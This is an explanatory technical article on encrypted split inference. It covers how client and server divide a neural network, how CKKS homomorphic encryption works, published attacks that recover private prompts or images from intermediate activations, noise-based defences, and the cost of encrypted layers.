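# Splitting a neural network and encrypting its intermediate activations: private inference and model secrecy

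## What encrypted split inference is

Encrypted split inference is a way of running a trained neural network on new input (inference) when one party owns the data and another owns the network. The data owner (the client) computes the first few layers on its own device, encrypts the intermediate result and sends it to the network's owner (the server). The server computes the remaining layers on this result without decrypting it, and returns an encrypted answer that only the client can read.

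The standard example comes from medicine. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) describes an institution that has trained a small network on patients' x-rays and would like others to use it, but does not want to give the network away. Suppose a hospital elsewhere has an x-ray that it may not share. If the hospital sent the image, or the institution handed over the network, one side would give up what it wanted to keep. With encrypted split inference, the image stays private and the institution hands over part of the network. The main design decision is how large that part should be.

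### A network as a chain of layers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, called its activation, and passes that to the next layer. In most layers, each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, meaning that each input is multiplied by a fixed factor, called a weight, and the results are added. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them and knows the order of the layers can run the model. The network also applies simple non-linear functions between the weighted sums. Without them, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The most common of these functions is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

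Li, Zhang and Au (2026), in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, write a network of M layers as

f = f_M ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

where the ring means "applied after", so that f_1 acts first. To split the network at layer q, the client takes its input x and computes the activation

h = f_q(… f_1(x))

and the server finishes the job:

y = f_M(… f_{q+1}(h)).

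The layers up to q are the client part, the rest are the server part, and the boundary between them is the split point. A deeper split means a larger q. The cut does not change the answer because, as Li and colleagues point out, the output of one stage is the complete input of the next. (Some networks have shortcut connections that carry numbers past several layers. There the cut has to fall where no shortcut crosses it, or the client has to send the shortcut's numbers too.)

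For example, *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021), a paper on an open-source privacy framework from the organisation OpenMined, used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network starts with two convolutional layers, which take weighted sums over small patches of the image, followed by a fully connected layer, which takes weighted sums over all of its inputs. A function then squares each number, and a last fully connected layer produces the scores. The server has three steps left to run if the client runs only the convolutional layers, but only one if the client runs everything up to and including the squaring.

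### Computing on encrypted numbers

With ordinary encryption, whoever wants to compute on the data must decrypt it first. Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the key add and multiply the hidden numbers. If E stands for encrypting, D for decrypting, and ⊕ and ⊗ for two operations on ciphertexts, then

D(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b

D(E(a) ⊗ E(b)) = a × b

and from these two operations one can build any polynomial. Most current work on encrypted neural networks uses a scheme called CKKS, after the initials of its four inventors. Cheon, Kim and colleagues, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, designed it for real numbers that need only be roughly right, which suits neural networks well.

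The client generates all the keys. Its secret key is a polynomial s with small coefficients, and it never leaves the client. The public key is a pair of polynomials (b, a), in which a is random and b = −a·s + e for some small random error e. All arithmetic on coefficients wraps around at a large number, the modulus. To encrypt a message m, the client picks a small random polynomial v and two more small errors and computes

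c0 = v·b + m + e0

c1 = v·a + e1.

To decrypt, it computes c0 + c1·s. The large terms containing v·a·s cancel, and what remains is

m + (v·e + e0 + e1·s),

the message plus a small error. Without s, the pair (c0, c1) looks like random noise. Telling it apart from random noise would mean solving a problem called ring learning with errors, for which nobody knows an efficient method, even on a quantum computer.

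The client also gives the server an evaluation key. Multiplying two ciphertexts yields three polynomials instead of the usual two, and the server uses this key to reduce the result to two. Rotation, described below, needs similar keys. None of these keys lets the server decrypt anything.

The error remains in the decrypted message, and CKKS treats it as one more rounding error, like those in any computer arithmetic. The client multiplies its numbers by a large scale factor before encrypting them, so that the error affects only the last digits. Hall and colleagues used a factor of 2^26, about 67 million.

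One ciphertext holds many numbers, each in its own slot. A polynomial with N coefficients provides N/2 slots, so the 8,192 coefficients in the digit experiment gave 4,096. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists the operations available to the server. It can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, and it can rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every number by the same number of positions, wrapping around at the ends. The server can also add unencrypted numbers to a ciphertext or multiply a ciphertext by them. It does this often, because it knows its own weights and doesn't need to encrypt them.

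In a toy example, the client holds the activation (3, 5) and encrypts it in a ciphertext with two slots and a scale factor of 1,000. The server holds the weights 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted sum of the two encrypted numbers should be 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6.

| Step | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| Client scales 3 and 5 and encrypts them | 3,002 | 5,001 |
| Server multiplies by its weights, scaled to 200 and 400 | 600,400 | 2,000,400 |
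| Server makes a copy and rotates it by one slot | 2,000,400 | 600,400 |
| Server adds the copy to the original | 2,600,800 | 2,600,800 |
| Server divides by 1,000 and rounds | 2,601 | 2,601 |
| Client decrypts and removes the scale factor | 2.601 | 2.601 |

The stray 2 and 1 in the top row are the encryption errors, and they produce a final error of 0.001. The server does the middle four steps without seeing any number in the two right-hand columns. Longer sums work the same way. Brutzkus and colleagues show that a weighted sum over d numbers, where d is a power of two, takes one multiplication and then log₂ d rounds of rotating and adding. The rotation is 1 slot in the first round, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. A sum over 4,096 numbers takes twelve rounds.

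The division by 1,000 causes the scheme's main limit. After a multiplication, the hidden number carries the scale factor twice, and a few more multiplications would push it past the modulus. The server therefore divides out one scale factor, which is called rescaling, but this shrinks the modulus by the same factor. A fresh ciphertext has room for a fixed number of these steps, called its multiplicative depth, and each multiplication uses up one level. When no levels remain, the server cannot multiply further unless it refreshes the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which Lim and colleagues describe as extremely compute-intensive and frequently the dominant bottleneck in encrypted language models.

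Rescaling was still a large improvement. According to Cheon and colleagues, it lets the bit length of the modulus grow in proportion to the depth of the computation, whereas earlier schemes needed exponential growth or computationally intensive workarounds such as bootstrapping. But a deeper computation still needs a larger modulus, which makes every ciphertext bigger and every operation slower. Each multiplication the client does on unencrypted data therefore leaves the server with less to compute and allows a smaller modulus, which speeds up the server's remaining operations.

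A second limit is that the server can only add and multiply. ReLU has to compare a number with zero, and CKKS has no comparison operation. Designers therefore replace ReLU with a polynomial. The simplest choice is to square the number, as in the digit network.

### One inference from start to finish

Setup happens once, before the first query. The server sends the client part to the client in readable form, and the two sides agree on the encryption parameters. The client generates its keys and sends the server the ones needed for multiplying and rotating. These keys can be large. In *Split HE* (Pereteanu, Alansary and Passerat-Palmbach, 2022), the rotation keys came to 641 megabytes. Each inference then runs as follows.

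1. The client runs layers 1 to q on its input, unencrypted, and obtains the activation h.
2. It scales h, packs the numbers into slots, encrypts them and sends the ciphertext, or several if h does not fit into one.
3. The server runs layers q+1 to M on the ciphertexts, using its weights in the clear.
4. It returns the encrypted output, typically one score for each possible answer.
5. The client decrypts the scores and picks the highest.

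The client makes the final choice because finding the highest score requires comparisons. The client and server each send one message, and the client is idle while the server computes.

### Two secrets, protected in different ways

The client wants to hide its input, the activation h and the final answer. The server wants to hide the weights of layers q+1 to M. It has already revealed the weights of layers 1 to q.

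Encryption protects the client's secret, usually with parameters chosen for 128-bit security, which means that the best known attack would take about 2^128 operations. The server's weights have no comparable guarantee. They never leave the server, but they stay secret only to the extent that the answers don't reveal them. In the two-number example, a client could submit (1, 0) and then (0, 1) and read both weights from the replies. Weights are much harder to recover this way when the server's part has several layers, but encryption doesn't add to the difficulty, because the client decrypts every answer.

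*Faster CryptoNets* (Chou, Beal and colleagues, 2018) sets two conditions for private inference: the user learns nothing about the model, and the model's provider learns nothing from the data. Split inference gives up part of the first condition by design. Even a network that runs entirely on the server may fall slightly short of it, because the encryption parameters depend on the computation's depth and so reveal a little about the network's structure.

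Most of this work assumes that the parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from what they see. A semi-honest server may store and analyse every ciphertext, but it runs the promised layers. A server that secretly substituted a model that needs less computation would violate this assumption, and the encryption would not reveal the switch to the client. A semi-honest client runs the agreed steps, but it may keep every answer and study the layers it holds.

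Researchers differ on which party they treat as a threat. Li and colleagues trust the client's device and focus their analysis on curious servers. They protect the model owner only by capping the share of weights that the device may hold. Hall and colleagues also consider a client who uses many queries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. They counter this by adding noise while training the model, a step separate from the encryption.

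### The two extremes and the history between them

If q = 0, the client holds no layers. It encrypts its raw input, and the server runs the whole network on ciphertexts. If q = M, the client holds the entire model and runs it locally. No data leaves the device, so there is nothing to encrypt, but the server's model is no longer secret. Lim and colleagues name two obstacles to this arrangement: the owner may not want to release the weights, and the user's device may be too weak to run them. Research on encrypted language models generally assumes that the client turns the words into lists of numbers before encrypting them. The network's first layer does this conversion, so strictly speaking these systems are split too, at a very shallow point, even when they are described as running the whole network on ciphertexts.

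The field began near q = 0 with *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016), which converted a trained network so that a cloud service could apply it to encrypted images of handwritten digits. The network was right 99% of the time and made about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC. It reached that rate by processing thousands of images together, with each ciphertext holding one pixel position and each slot holding a different image's value. A single image still took as long as a full batch, which was 205 seconds according to Brutzkus and colleagues and about 250 according to Chou and colleagues, who also put the encrypted image at 367.5 megabytes. Deeper networks were impractical because each further layer of multiplications made the ciphertexts larger and the operations slower.

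Splitting was developed for a different problem, that of letting several data owners, such as hospitals with few images each, train one network without pooling their data. In the scheme that Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, "Alice" runs the first layers on her data and sends the activation to "Bob", who runs the rest and sends back the corrections Alice needs to improve her layers. They showed that the result is identical to training in one place. Vepakomma and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, described further arrangements for medical use and called the split point the "cut layer".

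In both papers the activation was sent unencrypted. Gupta and Raskar argued that Bob could not recover the data from it without knowing Alice's weights. They also argued that he could not find the weights by search, because a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons has so many equivalent orderings that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Even if this argument holds for training, it does not apply to split inference, where the server built the client part and knows all its weights.

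Late in 2018 two groups combined the two ideas, without using the name. Chou and colleagues had the client run the generic early layers of a network and encrypted only the computation of the layers trained for the task. Brutzkus and colleagues had the client run the image network AlexNet almost to its end, and the server then applied a single layer of weighted sums to the encrypted result. This took 0.16 seconds and reached 81.6% accuracy, averaged over the classes, on photographs of 101 kinds of object. Their own fully encrypted network for small colour images took 730 seconds and reached 74.1%. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain a more than thousandfold difference in time. Brutzkus and colleagues also noted that a client that wants to offload work to the cloud gains little, since it still does most of the computing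 itself.

AlexNet was already public, so handing it to the client gave away nothing. Hall and colleagues went further in 2021 and split a model that the server regards as private. Their work was part of a programme called structured transparency, which concerns control over who learns what from an exchange of information. Moving one more fully connected layer and its squaring step to the client cut the server's encrypted computation from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds. They wrote that the savings come "at the cost of model secrecy" and that sharing too many layers exposes the model to theft. They measured the savings but did not run an attack to find out how many layers would be too many.

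## Deciding whether the activations need encryption

Encryption causes most of the slowdown in the design described so far. Without it, the client sends its activation as ordinary numbers and the server runs its layers at normal speed. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that plain split inference is three to five times slower than an ordinary cloud service, while homomorphic encryption is 100 to 1,000 times slower. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown from encryption at 10,000 to 100,000 times for models above 100 million parameters. These slowdowns make it worth checking whether the activation already hides the input well enough without encryption.

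The raw input stays on the device whether or not the activations are encrypted, but this is weak evidence of privacy. Agyemang and colleagues compared eight privacy techniques and recorded 0% leakage for split inference. Their test counted only sensitive text sent over the network in readable form, and activations contain no text. They rate the technique's privacy as "partial". Without encryption, the server also learns the model's answer unless the client runs the last layers as well as the first.

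A server can sometimes learn about a private input by looking at the activations, without running an attack. *Love or Hate?* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) plotted the activations after two convolutional layers of a small network that classifies heart recordings. Some of them closely followed the patient's original trace.

### How a server works back to the input

The most direct method is optimisation. The server usually built the client part, so it can run those layers itself. It starts from a random candidate input x′, computes the activation that x′ would produce, and measures how far this is from the activation h it received. It then adjusts x′ to shrink the distance, and repeats:

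x* = the x′ that minimises distance(F(x′), h)

where F is the client part. The calculation resembles training, except that the server changes the input and leaves the weights alone. For images, attackers often add a preference for smooth pictures, since natural images are mostly smooth.

Recovering text takes an extra step because the attacker cannot gradually adjust a token (a word or piece of a word). The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The attacker adjusts these numbers instead, then picks the token whose embedding is closest to the result.

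A server can also train an inverse network. It runs the client part on inputs of its own, collects the resulting pairs of activations and inputs, and trains a second network to turn one into the other. This works even without the client part's weights, provided the server can obtain activations for inputs it knows. The weakness is that the inverse network works best on inputs like those it was trained on. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, trained one on activations from the middle of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 97% on short prompts from the collection used for training and 66% on longer prompts from another. (The score is F1, which penalises both missed and invented tokens.)

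A third method, for language models, recovers the text exactly. In most current models, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, use this to recover a prompt one token at a time. Their algorithm, SipIt, tries tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most 640,000 trials, whereas trying whole prompts could take up to 32,000^20. In practice, SipIt uses gradients to try likely tokens first. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, it recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

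SipIt relies on a theorem that, under standard training, two different prompts produce the same activation with probability zero. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that there is therefore only one correct prompt to recover, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Small errors in the activations don't protect the client's prompt, because the recovery still succeeds if each error is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidate tokens.

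### What recent attacks recovered

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) ran the optimisation attack on ten language models, six from Qwen3 (0.6 to 30 billion parameters) and four from Falcon3 (1 to 10 billion). The client ran the first five blocks, where a block is the group of layers that a language model repeats many times. The prompts came from AlpacaEval (805 general questions averaging 36 tokens) and iCliniq (7,321 exchanges between patients and doctors averaging 112 tokens). The semi-honest server knew all the weights and made 2,000 adjustments per prompt.

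Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, recovered between 98.5% and 99.9% of the tokens in the average prompt on the Qwen3 models. On Falcon3 it recovered 92% from the smallest model and 99% from the largest, so using a larger model did not protect the prompt. Fan and Wang also compared ActInv with earlier attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. ActInv scored 99.5% and took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. An attack that used a second language model to guide the choice of tokens scored 98.5%, the optimisation attack of Dong and colleagues 88%, and a trained inverse model 43%. SipIt matched ActInv on shortened prompts but took six times as long.

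A test of depth moved the split from two blocks to seven on the smallest Qwen3. It also set half of each activation to zero, because the attack recovered too much from unprotected activations for differences to show. The share of tokens recovered fell from 98.9% to 69.8% on the general questions and from 99.6% to 75.8% on the medical ones. These drops overstate the effect of depth alone, since at five blocks the attack recovered 98.5% of the general questions' tokens without the zeroing and 85.5% with it.

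Cunningham measured leakage in a working system that split the 32-layer model Mistral 7B over the public internet. A local computer held the embedding table, the first two layers and the last two, and a rented server ran the 28 in between. The attack was deliberately simple. A small network, trained on about 880 examples, predicted each token from its activation alone. It got 58.8% of tokens right with two local layers on the input side, 44.3% with four, 44.8% with six and 34.8% with eight. Results varied by about 10% from run to run on a test set of 221 tokens, so the figures for four and six layers are indistinguishable. Each extra local layer added about 3 milliseconds per token, which is small compared with a network round trip of about 80 milliseconds.

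Cunningham calls these rates a lower bound on the vulnerability. They also apply only if the server lacks the weights of the client's layers, so with a public model like Mistral, the client must first retrain those layers privately. If the server supplied the client's layers, the far higher recovery rates from Fan and Wang are the better guide.

Dong and colleagues went deeper still, in the 32-layer Llama-2. The table shows their results beside the other two. The measures differ, so only the trend within each row can be compared.

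| Attack | Shallowest split | Deepest split |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham: small trained network, Mistral 7B | 58.8% after 2 layers | 34.8% after 8 |
| Fan and Wang: optimisation, half the activation zeroed, Qwen3-0.6B | 98.9% after 2 blocks | 69.8% after 7 |
| Dong and colleagues: optimisation, Llama-2 7B | 88.2% after 2 layers | 56.0% after 32 |

A deeper split thus lowered recovery by 24 to 32 percentage points. But recovery does not fall steadily with depth, and the drop depends on the attack. Dong and colleagues recovered more from layer 24 of Llama-2 (75%) than from layer 16 (69%). With better settings and a newer Llama model, they scored about 97% on long medical prompts from the middle layer, and 87% on a single prompt of 4,112 tokens.

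Depth seems to make the search harder without removing the information. Nikolaou and colleagues found that SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. The activations of different prompts also moved farther apart. In one Llama model, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Fan and Wang suggest, as a partial explanation, that the network's non-linear functions barely amplify an attacker's small errors. But their test of this idea is unconvincing because the correlation they report has the opposite sign to the one they predict.

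Image classifiers may behave differently because their layers usually get narrower with depth and discard detail. A language model's blocks all have the same width, which Dong and colleagues suspect is why their attacks succeed.

### Adding noise, and measuring what it buys

If the client adds random noise to the activation before sending it, the server can no longer match it exactly. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, tried to calculate how much protection a given amount of noise provides. Let J be the matrix that records how strongly each number in the activation responds to each number in the input, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The Fisher information of the noisy activation is

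I = JᵀJ / σ²

and the leakage measure, which they call dFIL, is the average of the diagonal entries of I. The attacker's mean squared error is then at least 1/dFIL. Doubling the noise quadruples this minimum error. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a minimum error of 1 means that the attacker does no better than guessing.

The bound requires added noise, so it gives no figure for an unprotected activation. It also holds only for an unbiased attacker, one whose guesses are right on average. Real attackers are biased because they use what they know about images to rule out implausible guesses. Maeng and colleagues tested such an attacker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that a setting of 1/dFIL = 10 stopped recognisable reconstruction at every split they tried. That result does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

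They also trained the network to need less noise and added a layer that compresses the activation before it leaves the device. The unprotected network was 93.1% accurate. With 1/dFIL = 10, accuracy was as follows:

| Split point | Noise alone | Noise, compression and training |
|---|---|---|
| After the first convolutional layer | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| After block 4 | 17.8% | 86.9% |
| After block 6 | 91.3% | 90.2% |

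Guessing would score 10%. Noise is therefore useless at the earliest split and has almost no drawback at the latest, where the attack failed even with little noise. A client that relies on noise needs a deep split, which gives the client more of the server's model.

Adding noise has worked less well on language models. Fan and Wang had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 4. On the smallest Qwen3 model, noise of strength 0.1 lowered the average grade from 3.16 (at the weakest noise tested) to 2.64, and the attack still recovered 87% of the tokens in general questions. Noise of strength 1 cut recovery to 3%, but the grade fell to 0.54. On the smallest Falcon3 model, the same noise ruined the answers, and the attack still recovered 68% of the tokens.

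Dong and colleagues tried noise calibrated for differential privacy, a formal guarantee that changing the input changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 5,000, the model had lost only a little accuracy and their inverse network remained equally effective, but an ε that large makes the guarantee meaningless in practice.

Fan and Wang's own defence, PriPert, sets part of the activation to zero, choosing the positions to maximise the attacker's error. With half the activation zeroed on the largest Qwen3, recovery on general questions fell to 41%, against 96% when the client zeroed the smallest values. The grade for accuracy and completeness was 2.73, compared with 3.75 when PriPert zeroed a tenth. This is the best of the lightweight defences for language models, but recovering two-fifths of a medical query may be enough to identify the complaint.

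A better-adapted attacker might also recover more. ActInv compares only the directions of two activations, but the candidate's values at the zeroed positions still affect its direction, so ActInv does not fully ignore the zeros, contrary to Fan and Wang's argument. They did not test an attacker that leaves those positions out. The pattern of zeros may also leak information, and *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) is designed to separate this leakage from that of the values.

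Other methods build the protection into training. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) describes NoPeek, which trains the network to reduce the correlation between inputs and activations. But a low correlation across a dataset doesn't limit how much of a particular input an attacker can recover.

### What encryption offers instead

Encryption protects the activations regardless of the attack, the kind of data or the split point, because every attack described above needs the unencrypted activations. It also protects the network's answer.

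Encrypting the activations can reduce accuracy only slightly. Khan and colleagues trained their heart-recording network with the activations encrypted and a single layer of weighted sums on the server. The best encrypted version was correct 65.4% of the time, compared with 67.7% without encryption. Encryption increased the time for a pass through the training data from 16 seconds to about 20 hours, and the two sides exchanged about 365,000 times as much data. Smaller encryption parameters cut the time to about two hours with almost the same accuracy. Inference is far less demanding than training because each input passes through the network once and no corrections flow back.

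### When plaintext activations are acceptable

A language model's intermediate activations need encryption if you would be unwilling to send the prompt itself unencrypted. Splitting the model without encryption can still be worthwhile, for instance to share the computing load, but it should not change how anyone handles the data. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that activations deserve the same legal protection as the prompts they encode.

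For images and sensor readings there is room for an exception, if four things hold:

- The answer is not sensitive, or the client computes the last layers itself.
- An attacker who knows the client part's weights has tried to reconstruct inputs from this particular network, at this split and with this noise, and has failed.
- Nobody would be harmed if the server learned a single fact about the input, such as the patient's sex. Maeng and colleagues did not test for this, and a blurred reconstruction does not rule it out.
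- The server's owner can afford to give away all the layers up to the split.

The last condition will often determine whether the activations need encryption. If the model's owner is willing to release only a few layers, the split must be shallow. Noise reduces accuracy most at a shallow split, so a client with sensitive data should encrypt the activations instead.

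## Setting up the encrypted layers: permitted operations, depth and message size

Once the client encrypts its activation, the server must build every remaining layer from additions, multiplications and rotations. This rules out some layers, and the number of successive multiplications in the others determines the message size and the server's running time.

### What the server part can contain

Fully connected and convolutional layers consist of weighted sums, so they run on ciphertexts without approximation. The server only has to put the right numbers in the right slots, which is called packing. *FHE-Compatible CNNs*, a conference tutorial (Ao, 2025), classifies the parts of an image network by what they need to run on ciphertexts. Convolutions and average pooling (which replaces each small patch with its mean) need packing. Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts a layer's output,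 works unchanged, while ReLU needs an approximation.

Packing also restricts the network's design. *TenSEAL* (Benaissa, Retiat and colleagues, 2021), which describes the encryption library that Hall and colleagues used, has a packing method that allows only one encrypted convolution, at the start of the network. Before encrypting an image, the client copies out every patch the convolution will process and lines the copies up in the slots. The server can then compute the whole convolution with one multiplication and a few rounds of rotating and adding. But the results come out in a different arrangement, and a second convolution would require reordering the slots under encryption, which is difficult. The problem doesn't arise if the client runs the convolutions itself, as in the digit network.

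Chielle, Liu and colleagues (2025) get around this differently in *Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Neural Networks using Low-Degree Polynomial Approximations and Structural Optimizations*. They give each channel (one of the parallel images that a convolution produces) its own ciphertext, leave any gaps between the numbers in place, and line up the next layer's weights with the gaps. They ran 31 convolutions in a row this way, but had to handle many more ciphertexts.

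Functions that compare or divide are harder to compute under encryption. Max pooling has to compare the numbers in each patch to find the largest, so designers train the network with average pooling instead. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, needs exponentials and a division. At the end of a classifier, the client can apply softmax after decrypting. In their heart-recording network, Khan and colleagues left the softmax, the max pooling and a variant of ReLU to the client. Language models also use softmax inside every block, where the server can't simply leave it out.

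| Part of the network | On ciphertexts | Levels used |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected or convolutional layer | Exact, after packing | 1 |
| Batch normalisation | Exact | 1, or 0 if merged with a neighbouring layer |
| Average pooling | Exact, after packing | 1, or 0 if the next layer does the division |
| Square | Exact | 1 |
| Polynomial of degree d | Exact | ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 |
| ReLU, max pooling, softmax | Only as an approximation | Depends on the polynomial |

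The server can avoid approximation by returning the encrypted numbers to the client whenever it reaches a function it can't compute. The client decrypts them, applies the exact ReLU and encrypts the result afresh, which also restores all the levels. Each exchange requires a round trip and shows the client numbers from inside the server's part of the network. If these are plain weighted sums, the client can solve for the weights, as in the two-number example. Encrypted language models already depend on the client in a similar way. Kun (2026), who works on Google's homomorphic encryption compiler HEIR, knows of none that can avoid a trip back to the client between inference steps. These models take seconds per token, even with hardware such as eight graphics cards.

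### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

A polynomial can follow ReLU closely only over a limited range. For inputs between −2 and 2, the quadratic that fits best by least squares is roughly

p(x) = 0.234x² + 0.5x + 0.188.

At x = 2 it gives 2.1, which is close enough, but at x = 10 it gives 28.6 instead of 10. If the next layer keeps that value at about the same size, the second polynomial returns 206 and the third about 10,000. Researchers call this problem escaping activations. It does little harm in networks with one or two squares, such as CryptoNets, but most attempts to train deep networks with quadratics have failed because of it.

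A polynomial of higher degree fits ReLU better but uses more levels. Repeated squaring reaches x^d in about log₂ d multiplications, and multiplying by the coefficients takes one more, so a polynomial of degree 4 uses three levels. One earlier system approximates ReLU with polynomials of degree 15, 15 and 27, each applied to the result of the one before, which by the same formula takes up to 16 levels for a single activation function. High-degree polynomials also tend to have tiny coefficients, which can round to zero. With ten binary digits after the point, this happens to any coefficient smaller than 1/2,048 in magnitude, and its term drops out.

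Chielle and colleagues made quadratics work in deeper networks by changing the training. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error + ζ × (average distance of the polynomials' inputs from the range −2 to 2)

where ζ is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. The distance is zero for inputs inside the range. They also cut off any input outside the range before it enters the polynomial, and phase the penalty in over the first four passes through the data. Neither measure is available at inference, since cutting off a number requires a comparison. By then the network must have learned to stay within range.

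Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the quadratic networks were on average 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the same networks with ReLU. An earlier training method, adapted to quadratics, lost 8 points. The loss was larger on harder tasks. The accuracy of ResNet-32, a network with 31 convolutions, fell from 95.2% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.4% to 56.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. To recover the loss, Chielle and colleagues fill unused slots with two or four separately trained copies of the network and average their scores, which takes no additional encrypted operations. They report that this matches or beats ReLU on most tasks, but the comparison somewhat favours their method because it sets several quadratic networks against one ReLU network, and averaging would have helped ReLU too.

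Splitting makes the approximation easier because the client part keeps its exact ReLUs, and only the server part's activation functions need replacing. If the server computes at most one square, as in the digit network, activations leaving the intended range are hardly a concern.

### Counting levels

The server part in Hall and colleagues' first experiment is a fully connected layer, a square and a second fully connected layer. Each uses one level, so the ciphertext needs three. In their second experiment the server runs only the last layer and needs one. In general, a server part with k pairs of linear layer and square, followed by a final linear layer, needs at least

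L = 2k + 1

levels. Each pair that moves to the client saves two.

Before any reduction, real networks need well over this minimum number of levels. Chielle and colleagues use the example of ResNet-18, which has 17 convolutions, each with a batch normalisation and an activation function, followed by average pooling and a linear layer. With degree-4 polynomials as the activation functions, it needs 17 + 17 + (17 × 3) + 1 + 1 = 87 levels. Chielle and colleagues reduce this number in four steps.

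| Change to ResNet-18 | Levels needed |
|---|---|
| Polynomials of degree 4 | 87 |
| Quadratics instead | 70 |
| Batch normalisation merged into neighbouring layers | 53 |
| Coefficients and divisors moved into neighbouring weights | 35 |
| Two multiplications for each rescaling | 18 |

The merging works because the server knows its own weights. If a convolution computes Σ wᵢxᵢ + β and the batch normalisation then multiplies by b₁ and adds b₀, a single layer with weights b₁wᵢ and constant b₁β + b₀ gives the same result. The third change rewrites the quadratic c₂x² + c₁x + c₀ as

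c₂ (x² + (c₁/c₂)x + c₀/c₂)

and lets the next layer multiply its weights by c₂. What is left in the bracket needs one level instead of two. The server makes both changes once, before the first query, and the network's answers stay the same. They bring ResNet-18 to 35 levels, which is the minimum of 2 × 17 + 1.

In the last step, the server performs two multiplications before dividing out both scale factors at once. The modulus must still be large enough for both factors, so this saves time more than it reduces message size.

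ResNet-18 can then run entirely on ciphertexts without bootstrapping, and so can ResNet-32 with 32 levels. For the smaller ResNet-20, inference was up to four times faster than in earlier systems that had to bootstrap. Networks of this size therefore no longer have to be split just to avoid bootstrapping, but splitting them still reduces the number of levels and so the size of everything the server handles.

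### From levels to kilobytes

Software for CKKS doesn't store the large modulus as one number. It chooses a set of primes whose product is the modulus, and represents each coefficient by its remainders after division by each prime. There is normally one prime per level, each close to the scale factor, and rescaling removes one. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials with N coefficients each, so

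size ≈ 2 × N × (number of primes) × (bytes per remainder).

The server repeats each operation for every prime in the modulus, so a larger modulus slows down every operation, including addition. The slowdown is greatest in the first layers after the split, because the ciphertext still has all its primes then.

The modulus also affects N. For a given N, a larger modulus makes the encryption easier to break because the encryption error is smaller relative to the modulus. OpenFHE, an open-source encryption library, therefore computes the smallest allowed N from the modulus and the desired security level, according to its guide (2025). For 128-bit security, the standard researchers published in 2018 allows a modulus of up to 54 bits for N = 2,048, 109 bits for 4,096, 218 bits for 8,192 and 438 bits for 16,384. A design that needs one bit more than the limit has to double N, which doubles the size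 of every ciphertext and more than doubles the time for most operations.

A smaller scale factor saves bits but reduces precision. The OpenFHE guide estimates that errors corrupt the last 12 to 25 bits of each number, depending on the depth. With Hall and colleagues' scale factor of 2^26, that would leave between 1 and 14 bits after the binary point. A classifier can tolerate fairly coarse numbers because its prediction depends only on the order of the scores.

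### The Syft 0.5 measurements

Hall and colleagues tested their digit network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using four cores of an Intel laptop processor. Both experiments used N = 8,192, 128-bit security and the same scale factor. The table shows the data size after each step, and an asterisk marks encrypted data.

| Data after each step | Server runs two linear layers and a square | Server runs one linear layer |
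|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3.47 KB | 3.47 KB |
| First convolution | 10.97 KB | 10.97 KB |
| Second convolution | 2.4 KB | 2.4 KB |
| Encryption, if it happens here | 269.86 KB* | – |
| First fully connected layer | 205.06 KB* | 529 bytes |
| Square | 139.6 KB* | 529 bytes |
| Encryption, if it happens here | – | 139.62 KB* |
| Second fully connected layer | 68.81 KB* | 68.76 KB* |
| Modulus | 140 bits | 88 bits |
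| Server's computing time | 4.17 seconds | 97 milliseconds |

The moduli differ by 52 bits, one 26-bit scale factor for each of the two levels saved. In the first experiment, the ciphertext shrinks by 65 to 71 KB with each level used. This is close to the 65.5 KB that the formula gives for one prime, which accounts for 2 × 8,192 remainders of four bytes each. After the square, the ciphertext is as large as the one the client sends in the second experiment, where the same single layer remains.

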